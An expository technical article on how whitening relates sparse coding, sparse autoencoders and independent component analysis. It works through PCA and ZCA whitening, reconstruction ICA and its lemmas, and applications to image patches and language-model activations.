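# Whitening and the equivalence of sparse autoencoders, sparse coding and independent component analysis

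## The claim and the three methods it connects

Sparse coding, sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis (ICA) are three methods for learning features from unlabelled data. A feature here is a direction in the space of inputs. For small patches of photographs, it might be a short edge, dark on one side and light on the other, at a certain place and angle. Each method is meant to find a set of features such that any input can be described as a weighted sum of a few of them. Sparse coding grew out of the study of the visual cortex, ICA out of signal processing, and autoencoders out of neural-network research. Their training objectives look different.

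In two short paragraphs of *Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders*, Johnson and Corcoran (2013) claimed that sparse autoencoders, sparse coding and independent component analysis (ICA) "all compute the same family of loss functions", but only when the input is approximately white. Data are white when their mean is zero and their covariance matrix is the identity, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and the variance is one in every direction. Raw data are seldom white. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness. Whitening removes this correlation with a linear transform.

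Some coders are linear in the input in some regions of input space and output exact zeros elsewhere. Johnson and Corcoran wrote that these "switched linear" coders perform best on whitened data, as Coates and colleagues had observed for several single-layer models. They added that the light reaching the eye is not statistically white, but neurons in the retina and in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, appear to whiten local patches of the image before the visual cortex processes them further.

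The claim combines a piece of mathematics, a pattern found in experiments and an analogy, and each needs a different kind of support. In their conclusion, Johnson and Corcoran call the connection between whitening and linear coders "poorly understood".

The mathematical part of the claim goes back to a 2011 Stanford paper by Le, Karpenko and colleagues, *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, which states it more cautiously. The paper proves the methods equivalent "under certain conditions" and gives whitening and linear coding as examples. The 2013 summary kept whitening but dropped linear coding. Johnson and Corcoran also added the words "only if", but the proof shows only that white input is sufficient, given the other conditions, and not that it is necessary. The 2011 paper also had nearly the opposite practical aim, which was to develop a version of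 ICA that would work on unwhitened data.

### Features, dictionaries and codes

A two-pixel example from the textbook *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009) introduces the vocabulary. The image is (1, 1), and there are three features, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The set of features is the dictionary, and the list of coefficients for how much of each feature goes into the image is the code. The code (0, 0, 1) reproduces the image exactly, as do (1, 1, 0) and any weighted average of the two, such as (½, ½, ½). The image alone does not determine the code, because there are three unknown coefficients and only two equations.

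This dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more features than the input has dimensions. A complete dictionary has as many features as the input has dimensions, and if those features are linearly independent, each input has exactly one code.

The usual way to choose among the codes of an overcomplete dictionary is to take the sparsest, the one with the fewest nonzero entries. Here that is (0, 0, 1), which has only one. Minimising the number of nonzero entries is a hard optimisation problem, so most methods minimise the sum of absolute values, the L1 norm, instead. That sum is 1 for (0, 0, 1), 2 for (1, 1, 0) and 1.5 for (½, ½, ½), so both criteria select the same code in this example.

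The same toy dictionary shows that the sparsest code is not a linear function of the image, which becomes a problem for the equivalence later on. The sparsest code for the image (1, 0) is (0, 1, 0), and for (0, 1) it is (1, 0, 0). The two images add up to (1, 1), but their codes add up to (1, 1, 0), which is not the sparsest code for (1, 1). No fixed matrix can therefore compute the sparsest code for every image.

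### The three objectives in one notation

Let $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ be the inputs, each a list of $n$ numbers. Let $W$ be a matrix with $k$ rows and $n$ columns, where row $W_j$ belongs to feature $j$, and let $h$ be a code with $k$ entries. The product $W^\top h$ is the sum of the features weighted by the entries of $h$, so $W^\top$ is the dictionary. A function $g$ penalizes each coefficient according to its distance from zero. It can be the absolute value or a smooth approximation such as $g(a) = \log\cosh a$, which behaves like $a^2/2$ near zero and like $|a|$ minus a constant far from zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of reconstruction relative to sparsity.

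**Sparse coding** solves

$$\min_{W,\;h^{(1)},\dots,h^{(m)}}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\lambda\,\big\|W^\top h^{(i)} - x^{(i)}\big\|_2^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} g\big(h^{(i)}_j\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to } \|W_j\|_2^2 \le c .$$

The first term is the squared error between the input and its reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on the code. The constant $c$ limits the length of each feature. The minimisation is over the codes as well as $W$, so each input needs its own optimisation. The procedure is to find the best $h$ for each input with the dictionary fixed, then adjust the dictionary slightly and repeat.

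The method dates from 1996, when Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a preference for sparse codes could by itself account for the response properties of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. They tried three penalty functions, including the absolute value and $\log(1+a^2)$, and got qualitatively similar results. They reasoned that, for code vectors of equal length, the penalty is smaller when the vector lies along an axis, with all its activity in one coefficient, than when the activity is spread evenly.

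Hyvärinen and colleagues also derive a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose an image is a sum of features plus Gaussian pixel noise of variance $s^2$, and the coefficients are independent with a sparse distribution. Then the most probable code minimises the bracket above, with $\lambda = 1/(2s^2)$ and $g$ equal to the negative logarithm of the coefficient's probability density. A large $\lambda$ means assuming very little noise.

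**A sparse autoencoder** (SAE) does away with the search. A network computes the code in one pass and then reconstructs the input from it:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\lambda\,\big\|W^\top h^{(i)} - x^{(i)}\big\|_2^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} g\big(h^{(i)}_j\big)\Big], \qquad h^{(i)} = \sigma\big(Wx^{(i)} + b\big).$$

Here $b$ is a list of $k$ offsets, or biases, and $\sigma$ is an activation function applied to each entry separately. It may be a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, or a rectifier, $\max(0, a)$, which can output exactly zero. The weights in this version are tied, meaning that the encoder uses $W$ and the decoder uses its transpose. Le and colleagues write a slightly more general form with a second bias and an activation function on the output. They also allow another sparsity penalty, which keeps each unit's average activity near a low target.

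Sparse autoencoders are attractive because they are fast. As Johnson and Corcoran point out, sparse coding needs a full optimisation to encode an input, whereas the autoencoder needs one matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity. But using an autoencoder means assuming that a function this simple can produce good coefficients.

Researchers now also use SAEs to study what a language model computes, a use that neither the 2011 nor the 2013 paper covered. They train SAEs on the model's activation vectors, usually with many more features than dimensions, and look for features that match recognisable concepts. Whitening was a standard first step in classical sparse coding, but according to *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), modern SAE training makes little use of it.

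**ICA** starts from a model of where the data come from. Each input is a mixture $x = As$, in which the entries of $s$ are statistically independent and non-Gaussian and the matrix $A$ is unknown. The task is to find the matrix $W$ that undoes the mixing, so that $Wx$ recovers $s$. The early work, by Jutten and Hérault among others, was about separating mixed signals, such as several sound sources in one recording. When $W$ is square, the log-probability that the model assigns to an input is

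$$\log p(x) = \log|\det W| + \sum_{j} \log p_j(W_j x),$$

where $p_j$ is the density of component $j$ and $|\det W|$ is the factor by which $W$ stretches volumes. A matrix with orthonormal rows is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and leaves volumes alone, so the determinant term drops out. Writing $g$ for $-\log p_j$ leaves the form that Le and colleagues use:

$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g\big(W_j x^{(i)}\big) \quad\text{subject to } WW^\top = I .$$

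There is no reconstruction term, and the code is simply $Wx$.

Whitening is implicit in this objective. If the data have covariance $C$, the outputs $Wx$ have covariance $WCW^\top$. For white data this is just $WW^\top$, so the constraint requires the outputs to be uncorrelated and have unit variance, as independent components (scaled to unit variance) must be anyway. For raw data the constraint makes the rows of $W$ perpendicular in pixel space, and as Hyvärinen and colleagues observe, nothing in the ICA model justifies that.

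ICA is also broader than sparse coding in one respect, because its components have to be non-Gaussian but need not be sparse. The mean brightness of an image patch, for example, often has a nearly uniform distribution, which is flatter than a Gaussian, and a method that only maximises sparseness will mishandle it. Nearly all the other components of natural images are sparse, so Hyvärinen and colleagues can treat sparse coding with linear features as a special case of ICA without losing much.

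### The same edges from all three

The look of the features first made people suspect a connection. Olshausen and Field trained 192 features on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. The great majority were oriented edges or bars, each confined to one part of the patch and tuned to one scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, instead gives patterns that spread over the whole patch.

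In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) assess overcompleteness by comparing the number of code elements with the effective dimensionality of the input. This can be lower than the number of pixels, because the data may hardly vary in some directions. A dictionary of 192 features for 256 pixels can therefore be overcomplete.

In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) got similar features from ICA. They took 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four outdoor scenes, whitened them and learned 144 filters, many of them localised and oriented. Sparse autoencoders also learn edge detectors from image patches, and Le and colleagues say this shared result is why researchers had suspected that the three methods were closely related.

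The resemblance is fairly weak evidence for a shared objective. Natural images are full of edges, so quite different procedures for extracting sparse structure could all find them. Olshausen and Field said their own result should surprise nobody, since it reflects the localised, oriented structure of the images.

Both experiments also used whitened images. Olshausen and Field filtered their photographs to flatten the spectrum, because the squared error otherwise gives most of its weight to low spatial frequencies, where natural images have most of their variance. Bell and Sejnowski repeated their training without whitening and got qualitatively similar filters, but much more slowly. Their algorithm can work without whitening because it has no constraint $WW^\top = I$. It follows the gradient of an objective that keeps the determinant term, so training can build the decorrelation into $W$.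 Only the constrained form of ICA depends on whitening, and this is the form that Le and colleagues connect to the other two methods.

### What keeps the features from collapsing

If any of these objectives contained only its sparsity term, setting $W = 0$ would trivially minimize it by making every coefficient zero. Fixing the length of each row of $W$ at one does not help much, because every row can then settle on the same direction, whichever gives the sparsest output. Each method therefore needs a way to rule out empty and duplicate features, which Le and colleagues call "non-degeneracy control". ICA differs from the other two methods in how it does this.

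| Method | Code for an input $x$ | What prevents zero or duplicate features | More features than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | best $h$, found by search | reconstruction error, with a bound on feature length | yes |
| Sparse autoencoder, tied weights | $\sigma(Wx + b)$ | reconstruction error | yes |
| ICA | $Wx$ | the constraint $WW^\top = I$ | no |

In ICA, the constraint $WW^\top = I$ prevents both zero features and duplicate features by itself, because it sets the squared lengths of the rows (the diagonal entries) to one and the inner products between rows (the off-diagonal entries) to zero. The determinant term in the unconstrained version has a similar effect, since $\log|\det W|$ goes to minus infinity as a row shrinks to zero or two rows become equal. But an $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so this kind of ICA cannot learn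 an overcomplete dictionary, which would need more than $n$ features.

Sparse coding relies on reconstruction error to penalize zero and duplicate features. If every feature in the dictionary is zero, the error is as large as the input. A complete dictionary has only as many features as the data has dimensions, so if one feature copies another, the dictionary can't reconstruct some direction of the data.

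Reconstruction does not fix the scale of the features. If every feature becomes ten times longer and every coefficient ten times smaller, the reconstruction is unchanged but the L1 penalty falls to a tenth of its value. The bound $c$ on the length of each row prevents this. Olshausen and Field instead kept adjusting the length of each feature so that all the coefficients had equal variance.

An autoencoder with tied weights doesn't need a separate bound on feature lengths, because it uses the same matrix $W$ to encode and decode. Suppose there is one input number $x$, one weight $w$ and no nonlinearity. The code is $wx$ and the reconstruction is $w^2x$, which matches the input only if $w$ is 1 or −1. Shrinking the weight to make the code smaller therefore spoils the reconstruction. Johnson and Corcoran describe tied weights as "an implicit orthonormality constraint on the dictionary" for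 roughly this reason. An autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder weights has to limit the feature lengths some other way.

When the dictionary is overcomplete, requiring reconstruction constrains the features less than requiring orthonormality, because a subset of $n$ features can reconstruct every input without the rest. Le and colleagues note that the surplus rows of $W$ may then shrink to zero, and they add a constraint on the row lengths to prevent this.

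The methods therefore differ in two ways. The first is how each computes its code. Le and colleagues remove this difference through simplifying assumptions. They give the autoencoder a linear activation and no biases, and for sparse coding they replace the search with the explicit code $h = Wx$ and ignore the bound on feature length. Both objectives then become the same function of $W$, whether or not the data are white. The second difference is between reconstruction error and the constraint $WW^\top = I$. Such assumptions cannot remove it, because the constraint concerns only $W$, while the reconstruction error is an average over the data and changes with them. For a linear coder, however, that average depends on the data only through their second-moment matrix, the average of $xx^\top$, which is always the identity for white data.

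## What whitening does to data, and what it leaves undone

Whitening uses only the mean and covariance matrix of the data. Subtracting the mean from every input and averaging $xx^\top$ over the centred inputs gives the covariance matrix $C$, which has the eigendecomposition $C = UDU^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the principal directions. The diagonal matrix $D$ holds the eigenvalues $d_1, \dots, d_n$, which are the variances of the data along those directions. Whitening multiplies each centred input's coordinate along direction $i$ by $1/\sqrt{d_i + \varepsilon}$, where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the whitening is exact, and the whitened data have variance one in every direction.

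Take two neighbouring pixels. The brightness of each has variance 5, and their covariance is 3, so their correlation is 0.6:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The data have variance 8 along one principal direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, in which both pixels brighten. They have variance 2 along the other, $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, in which one pixel brightens as the other darkens.

PCA whitening, which takes its name from principal component analysis, keeps the principal directions as the new coordinates. Its matrix is

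$$V_{\text{PCA}} = D^{-1/2}U^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4 \\ -1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix},$$

so one output is a quarter of the pixels' sum and the other is half their difference. ZCA whitening, short for zero-phase component analysis, adds a rotation back to the original axes:

$$V_{\text{ZCA}} = UD^{-1/2}U^\top = \frac{1}{4\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.53 & -0.18 \\ -0.18 & 0.53 \end{pmatrix}.$$

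Each output now corresponds to one pixel again, and equals 0.53 times that pixel's value minus 0.18 times its neighbour's. An input of (4, 2), measured from the mean, becomes (1.5, −1) under PCA whitening and (1.77, 0.35) under ZCA whitening. In both cases, $VCV^\top$ is the identity matrix.

Bell and Sejnowski coined the name ZCA. On their photographs, each ZCA filter had a centre one pixel wide with a surround of opposite sign, and the filters for different pixels were shifted copies of one another. The PCA filters were waves that covered the whole patch. A ZCA-whitened photograph is therefore still recognisable, as *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) points out, whereas a PCA-whitened one is not.

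Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) proved in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that the ZCA matrix moves the data less than any other whitening matrix, measured by the average squared distance between an input and its whitened version. In the two-pixel example, this distance is about 3.5 for ZCA and 6 for PCA. PCA whitening instead packs as much of the original variation as possible into the first few outputs.

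### When the choice of whitening matters

There are infinitely many other whitening matrices. If $z$ is white and $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), then the covariance of $Qz$ is $QIQ^\top = I$, so $Qz$ is white too. Conversely, any two whitened versions of the same data differ only by an orthogonal matrix. In the example, rotating the PCA output by 45 degrees gives the ZCA output.

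For many feature learners, this rotation makes no difference. Suppose a method trained on $z$ learns the feature matrix $W$. On the rotated data $Qz$, the matrix $WQ^\top$ produces the same codes, because $WQ^\top Qz = Wz$. Its rows have the same lengths and inner products as those of $W$. Each reconstruction rotates with the data, so the squared error is also unchanged. The sparse coding, sparse autoencoder and ICA objectives therefore each have the same minimum whether the data is whitened with PCA or ZCA.

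The choice of whitening transform does matter to methods that treat coordinates individually. Le and colleagues trained networks in which each feature connects only to a small region of the image. These networks need each input to have a location in the image, which PCA outputs lack. Penalties on individual weights and optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight also depend on the axes.

Some PCA coordinates are also poorly determined, which is a further drawback. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the plane they span fits the data almost equally well. Hyvärinen and colleagues computed the hundredth principal component of image patches from ten random samples and got ten visibly different patterns. The ZCA matrix $UD^{-1/2}U^\top$ is much less sensitive to this, because rotating eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue leaves it unchanged.

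### Uncorrelated but not independent

Two zero-mean variables $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated if the average of $ab$ is zero. They are independent if their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Independence is a much stronger condition because it implies that $g_1(a)$ and $g_2(b)$ are uncorrelated for every pair of functions $g_1$ and $g_2$, whereas whitening guarantees this only for $a$ and $b$ themselves.

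White data can still have dependent coordinates. Suppose the data take the values $(\sqrt2, 0)$, $(-\sqrt2, 0)$, $(0, \sqrt2)$ and $(0, -\sqrt2)$ with equal probability. Each coordinate has mean zero and variance one, and their product is always zero, so the data are white. But the coordinates are dependent, since one is zero exactly when the other is not. Rotating the data by 45 degrees gives the four points $(\pm1, \pm1)$, still equally likely, and the coordinates are now independent. The covariance matrix is the identity before and after the rotation, so it cannot be used to find the axes along which the coordinates are independent.

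For complete ICA, with as many components as dimensions, whitening still determines about half of the mixing matrix's free parameters. In the model $x = As$, with independent components $s$ of unit variance, the covariance of $x$ is $C = AA^\top$. Whitening with a matrix $V$ gives $z = VAs$, and $(VA)(VA)^\top = VCV^\top = I$, so $VA$ is orthogonal. The whitened data are therefore a rotation of the components, however skewed the original mixing was, and ICA has only that rotation left to find.

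Counting parameters gives the same result. A mixing matrix for $n$ dimensions has $n^2$ entries, but a covariance matrix is symmetric and has only $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries. Bell and Sejnowski used 12-by-12 patches, which have 144 dimensions, so the mixing matrix has 20,736 unknown entries. The covariances provide 10,440 constraints, and the remaining 10,296 degrees of freedom describe the rotation.

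Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with two sparse components, which form a star with arms along the axes when plotted against each other. Mixing the components skews the star. Whitening makes its arms perpendicular again but leaves the star rotated by an unknown angle.

Bell and Sejnowski split their training the same way. They applied ZCA whitening (scaled by two, to suit their nonlinearity) and then learned a second matrix, starting from the identity, that should be roughly a rotation. They describe PCA, ZCA and ICA as members of one set of decorrelating matrices. PCA filters are local in frequency and spread out in space, ZCA filters are the reverse, and ICA filters lie in between. But they warn that an ICA solution may not exist, because real images may not be linear mixtures of independent components. If they are not, no rotation can make the outputs fully independent.

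If the data are Gaussian, no rotation can be singled out after whitening. The density of white Gaussian data is proportional to $\exp(-\|z\|^2/2)$, which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the data doesn't change its distribution. The coordinates are independent in every rotation, because uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates are independent. A sparsity penalty can't distinguish the rotations either, because the average of $|w^\top z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, for every unit vector $w$. For the four-point data, by contrast, this average ranges from 0.71 along the original axes to 1 along the diagonals.

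Minimising this penalty would select the original axes, where the coordinates are dependent. The independent coordinates take only the values 1 and −1, so they are as far from sparse as unit variance allows.

### A different measure of error

Whitening also changes what counts as a good reconstruction. Let $\hat x$ be the reconstruction of $x$, and let $z = Vx$ and $\hat z = V\hat x$ be their whitened versions. Then

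$$\|z - \hat z\|_2^2 = (x-\hat x)^\top V^\top V\,(x - \hat x) = (x-\hat x)^\top C^{-1}(x-\hat x).$$

The second step holds for every exact whitening matrix because, as Kessy and colleagues note, $VCV^\top = I$ implies $V^\top V = C^{-1}$. Squared error in whitened coordinates is therefore squared error in the original coordinates weighted by the inverse covariance. Whitening multiplies the squared error along principal direction $i$ by $1/d_i$.

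In the two-pixel example, the errors (1, 1) and (−1, 1) both have squared length 2. After whitening, their squared lengths are 0.25 and 1, so an error in the difference between the pixels counts four times as much as an error of the same size in their common brightness. A reconstruction that keeps only the common brightness misses 20% of the variance in the raw data (2 of 10 units), but half the variance in the whitened data.

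The gap can be far larger in language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large activation values put most of the variance along a single principal direction. Their standard SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left about a third of the variance outside that direction unexplained. When they whitened the activations before training, and undid the whitening before measuring the error, the unexplained share outside the top direction fell from 32.3% to 19.6%, while the unexplained share of the total rose from 0.04% to 0.096%, as one would expect from the new weights. The trade was much smaller in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma-2-2B, where the top direction is less dominant, whitening made both figures slightly worse.

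The inverse-covariance weighting applies only if training measures the error in whitened coordinates. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, the encoder and the sparsity penalty work on whitened activations, but the training procedure transforms the reconstruction back to the original coordinates before computing its error. The reconstruction loss therefore still favours strong directions over weak ones. The paper suggests that its whitened SAEs may use capacity on noisy directions. If so, the cause must be the sparsity penalty or the course of training.

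Whitening can increase the overall share of noise in the data, because it scales up the weakest directions, which often have the least signal. Suppose both directions of the two-pixel data contain noise of variance 1. Noise then makes up one eighth of the variance in the direction with variance 8 and half of it in the direction with variance 2. Across both directions, noise makes up 20% of the total variance before whitening and about 31% afterwards. The proportion of noise within each direction stays the same, but the noisier direction now contributes as much to the total variance as the other.

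### Approximate whitening

The constant $\varepsilon$ limits this amplification. The variance along direction $i$ becomes $d_i/(d_i+\varepsilon)$, which is close to one when $d_i$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$ and close to zero when it is much smaller. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ in the two-pixel example gives variances of 0.89 and 0.67. In images the weak directions are mostly fine detail, so *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* describes $\varepsilon$ as a low-pass filter as well as a numerical safeguard. *Isotropy Matters* (2024), a paper on embedding-based code search, uses $\varepsilon$ to control the strength of whitening and calls the result Soft-ZCA.

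Because $\varepsilon$ is added to variances, its effect depends on the scale of the data. Delisle and Tan set it to one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all directions except the top one together hold only about 0.1% of the variance, so at most about a dozen of them can have a variance as large as $\varepsilon$. The transform multiplies all the weaker ones by nearly the same factor. It therefore mainly shrinks the top direction and a few others, and the output is still far from white.

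Discarding the weak directions before rescaling also limits noise. The standard preprocessing in the textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues removes each patch's mean brightness, keeps the strongest quarter of the principal components and whitens those. For a 32-by-32 patch, this leaves 256 of 1,024 dimensions. The textbook also describes a gentler filter, which multiplies the whitening factor at each frequency by the signal's share of the power at that frequency. This would multiply the whitened outputs for the two noisy directions above by 7/8 and 1/2.

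The covariance matrix is hard to compute for large images. An image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 dimensions, so its covariance matrix has 40,000 rows and columns, or 1.6 billion entries. Le and colleagues gave this example in 2011 as a reason to want a method that doesn't need exact whitening. Computers have improved since, but the number of entries grows with the fourth power of the image's width and reaches a trillion at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The time for an eigendecomposition grows faster still, roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions. These computations are much easier for language-model activations. The two models in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* have 768 and 2,304 dimensions at the layers it used, so the reason to whiten their activations only partially is noise rather than computation.

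Photographs can be whitened without computing a covariance matrix. The covariance of two pixels depends almost entirely on the distance between them, and Hyvärinen and colleagues show that the principal directions must then be sinusoids, with variances equal to the power at each spatial frequency. A Fourier transform can therefore replace the eigendecomposition. In natural images, amplitude falls roughly in proportion to $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency, so multiplying each frequency component by $f$ flattens the spectrum. This is called 1/f whitening.

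Left unchecked, the factor $f$ would amplify the finest detail most, so the filter needs a cut-off. Olshausen and Field used

$$R(f) = f\,e^{-(f/f_0)^4}, \qquad f_0 = 200 \text{ cycles per picture},$$

on photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. The exponential hardly matters at 100 cycles, where it leaves 94% of the amplitude that pure whitening would give. It leaves 37% at 200 cycles and 7% at 256, the finest horizontal or vertical grating that such a picture can hold. Their reason for the cut-off was to remove artefacts of the rectangular pixel grid, which can represent finer gratings along its diagonals than along its rows and columns.

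The filtered images are thus deliberately not white at high frequencies. They are not exactly white at lower frequencies either, because the filter treats all orientations alike, but in real photographs the correlation between pixels is strongest along horizontal lines. ICA works poorly on such imperfectly whitened data when it uses a hard orthonormality constraint, and better when it uses Le and colleagues' reconstruction penalty instead.

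### Scaling and normalisation

Two common preprocessing steps resemble whitening but leave correlations in place. One divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives every coordinate unit variance but, as Kessy and colleagues point out, does not remove correlations. In the two-pixel example, both pixels already have the same variance, so this step only shrinks the cloud. The correlation stays at 0.6, and one principal direction still has four times the variance of the other.

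The other step normalises each example separately, for instance by dividing it by its own length. This evens out differences in contrast between bright and faint patches. Unlike whitening, it ignores how coordinates vary together across the data set, and it is not linear, because the divisor changes from one input to the next. If the two-pixel data are Gaussian, scaling every example to length one reduces the ratio between the two directions from four to two, but the data still vary most along the diagonal.

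| Treatment of the two-pixel data | Variance along (1, 1) | Variance along (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 2 |
| each coordinate divided by its standard deviation | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| each example scaled to length one (Gaussian data) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| whitening with ε = 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| exact whitening | 1 | 1 |

In practice, whitening and per-example normalisation can have opposite effects. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B on activations normalised one example at a time, by subtracting the mean across coordinates and dividing by the length. The unexplained share of the variance outside the top direction rose from 0.323 to 0.474, whereas whitening had lowered it.

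## Why white input turns reconstruction error into an orthogonality penalty

The constraint $WW^\top = I$ makes standard ICA awkward to train. After every gradient step the algorithm has to replace $W$ by $(WW^\top)^{-1/2}W$ to make its rows orthonormal again, and when $W$ has more rows than columns even this is impossible. Le and colleagues dropped the constraint and added the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder with tied weights. They called the result reconstruction ICA, or RICA:

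$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\lambda\,\big\|W^\top W x^{(i)} - x^{(i)}\big\|_2^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} g\big(W_j x^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

They sum the sparsity term over the inputs instead of averaging it, which only changes the scale of $\lambda$. Because $W$ can now be any matrix, a general-purpose optimiser can train it, and the user can choose any number of features. RICA has since become a standard tool, and MathWorks' documentation page *ReconstructionICA* describes a ready-made version.

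Le and colleagues admit that the swap looks arbitrary at first, but two short lemmas justify it for white data.

### The two lemmas

Let $M = W^\top W - I$, a symmetric matrix with $n$ rows and columns. The reconstruction error for an input $x$ is then $Mx$. Its squared length is a single number, so it equals its own trace (the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix), and the trace of a product does not change when the first factor moves to the end. This gives

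$$\begin{aligned}
\frac1m\sum_i \big\|Mx^{(i)}\big\|_2^2 &= \frac1m\sum_i x^{(i)\top} M M x^{(i)} \\
&= \frac1m\sum_i \operatorname{tr}\big(M x^{(i)}x^{(i)\top} M\big) \\
&= \operatorname{tr}(MSM), \qquad S = \frac1m\sum_i x^{(i)}x^{(i)\top}.
\end{aligned}$$

The data enter only through their second-moment matrix $S$. For white data $S = I$, and what remains is $\operatorname{tr}(M^2)$, the sum of the squared entries of $M$:

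$$\frac1m\sum_i \big\|W^\top Wx^{(i)} - x^{(i)}\big\|_2^2 = \big\|W^\top W - I\big\|_F^2 .$$

This is the first lemma. The two sides are equal for every $W$, so replacing one with the other changes neither the gradients nor the minima, for any $\lambda$. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, so the inputs may be sparse or Gaussian, and their coordinates may depend on each other as long as they are uncorrelated.

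The penalty $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$ concerns the columns of $W$, whereas ICA's constraint concerns the rows. The second lemma closes this gap. Expanding both squares gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\|W^\top W - I_n\|_F^2 &= \operatorname{tr}(W^\top W W^\top W) - 2\operatorname{tr}(W^\top W) + n,\\
\|WW^\top - I_k\|_F^2 &= \operatorname{tr}(WW^\top W W^\top) - 2\operatorname{tr}(WW^\top) + k .
\end{aligned}$$

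Each trace in the upper line equals the one below it, because moving a factor from the front of a product to the back does not change the trace. The two penalties therefore differ by $n - k$, which does not depend on $W$ and so does not affect training.

A single feature in two dimensions shows where the constant comes from. The row $W = (0.6, 0.8)$ has length one, so its row penalty is zero. Its column penalty is 1, because

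$$W^\top W - I = \begin{pmatrix} -0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & -0.36 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the squares of these four entries add up to 1. One feature cannot reconstruct the direction perpendicular to it, and white data have variance one in that direction, whichever it is. In general, $k$ orthonormal features leave out $n-k$ directions and pay one unit of error for each.

### When the variances are unequal

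Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the principal directions of $S$ and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ its eigenvalues. For data with zero mean these are the variances. The reconstruction error becomes

$$\operatorname{tr}(MSM) = \sum_{i=1}^n d_i\,\|Mu_i\|_2^2 ,$$

while the orthonormality penalty is the same sum without the weights $d_i$. On raw data, then, reconstruction still penalises departures from orthonormality, but in proportion to how much the data vary in the direction concerned.

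In an example with $S = \operatorname{diag}(4, 0.25)$, one feature lies along each axis. If the feature on the strong axis has a squared weight of 0.5 instead of 1, the autoencoder returns half of that coordinate, and the average squared error is $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$. The same squared weight on the weak axis gives an error of $0.25 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0625$, a sixteenth as much. On white data, both errors would be 0.25.

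If whitening is only approximate, the formula also shows how much the mismatch matters. Suppose every eigenvalue of $S$ lies between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. Then each weight in the sum does too, and

$$(1-\delta)\,\|M\|_F^2 \;\le\; \operatorname{tr}(MSM) \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|M\|_F^2 .$$

If the variances are within 10% of one, the two penalties agree to within 10% for every $W$. A scale factor common to all directions can be absorbed into $\lambda$. The two-pixel data whitened with $\varepsilon = 1$ had variances of 0.89 and 0.67. After multiplying $\lambda$ by their midpoint, 0.78, the penalties agree to within about 14%.

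Users normally choose $\lambda$ by trial and error, so a discrepancy of this size in the penalty seems tolerable, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the learned features are equally close. When the data are nearly Gaussian, very different rotations have almost the same sparsity, and a small change in the penalty can change which one minimises the objective. If whitening leaves some directions with almost no variance, as it does under strong regularisation, the lower bound is close to zero and barely constrains the penalty.

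The sparsity term makes the unequal weights matter. It favours short features, and the reconstruction error holds them up. Suppose the two coordinates are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and let $g$ be the absolute value. A feature of length $w$ along an axis with variance $v$ adds $\lambda v(1-w^2)^2 + w\,\mathbb{E}|x|$ to the objective, where $\mathbb{E}|x|$ is the average absolute value of the coordinate. Setting the derivative to zero gives

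$$1 - w^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}|x|}{4\lambda w v}.$$

Because $\mathbb{E}|x|$ grows with the standard deviation and $v$ with its square, the shortfall is roughly proportional to one over the standard deviation. With $\lambda = 2$, the squared weight is 0.95 on the strong axis and 0.80 on the weak one, compared with 0.91 on both axes for white data. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective is lowest when the weak feature disappears, whereas for white data both features would remain, each with a squared weight of 0.80.

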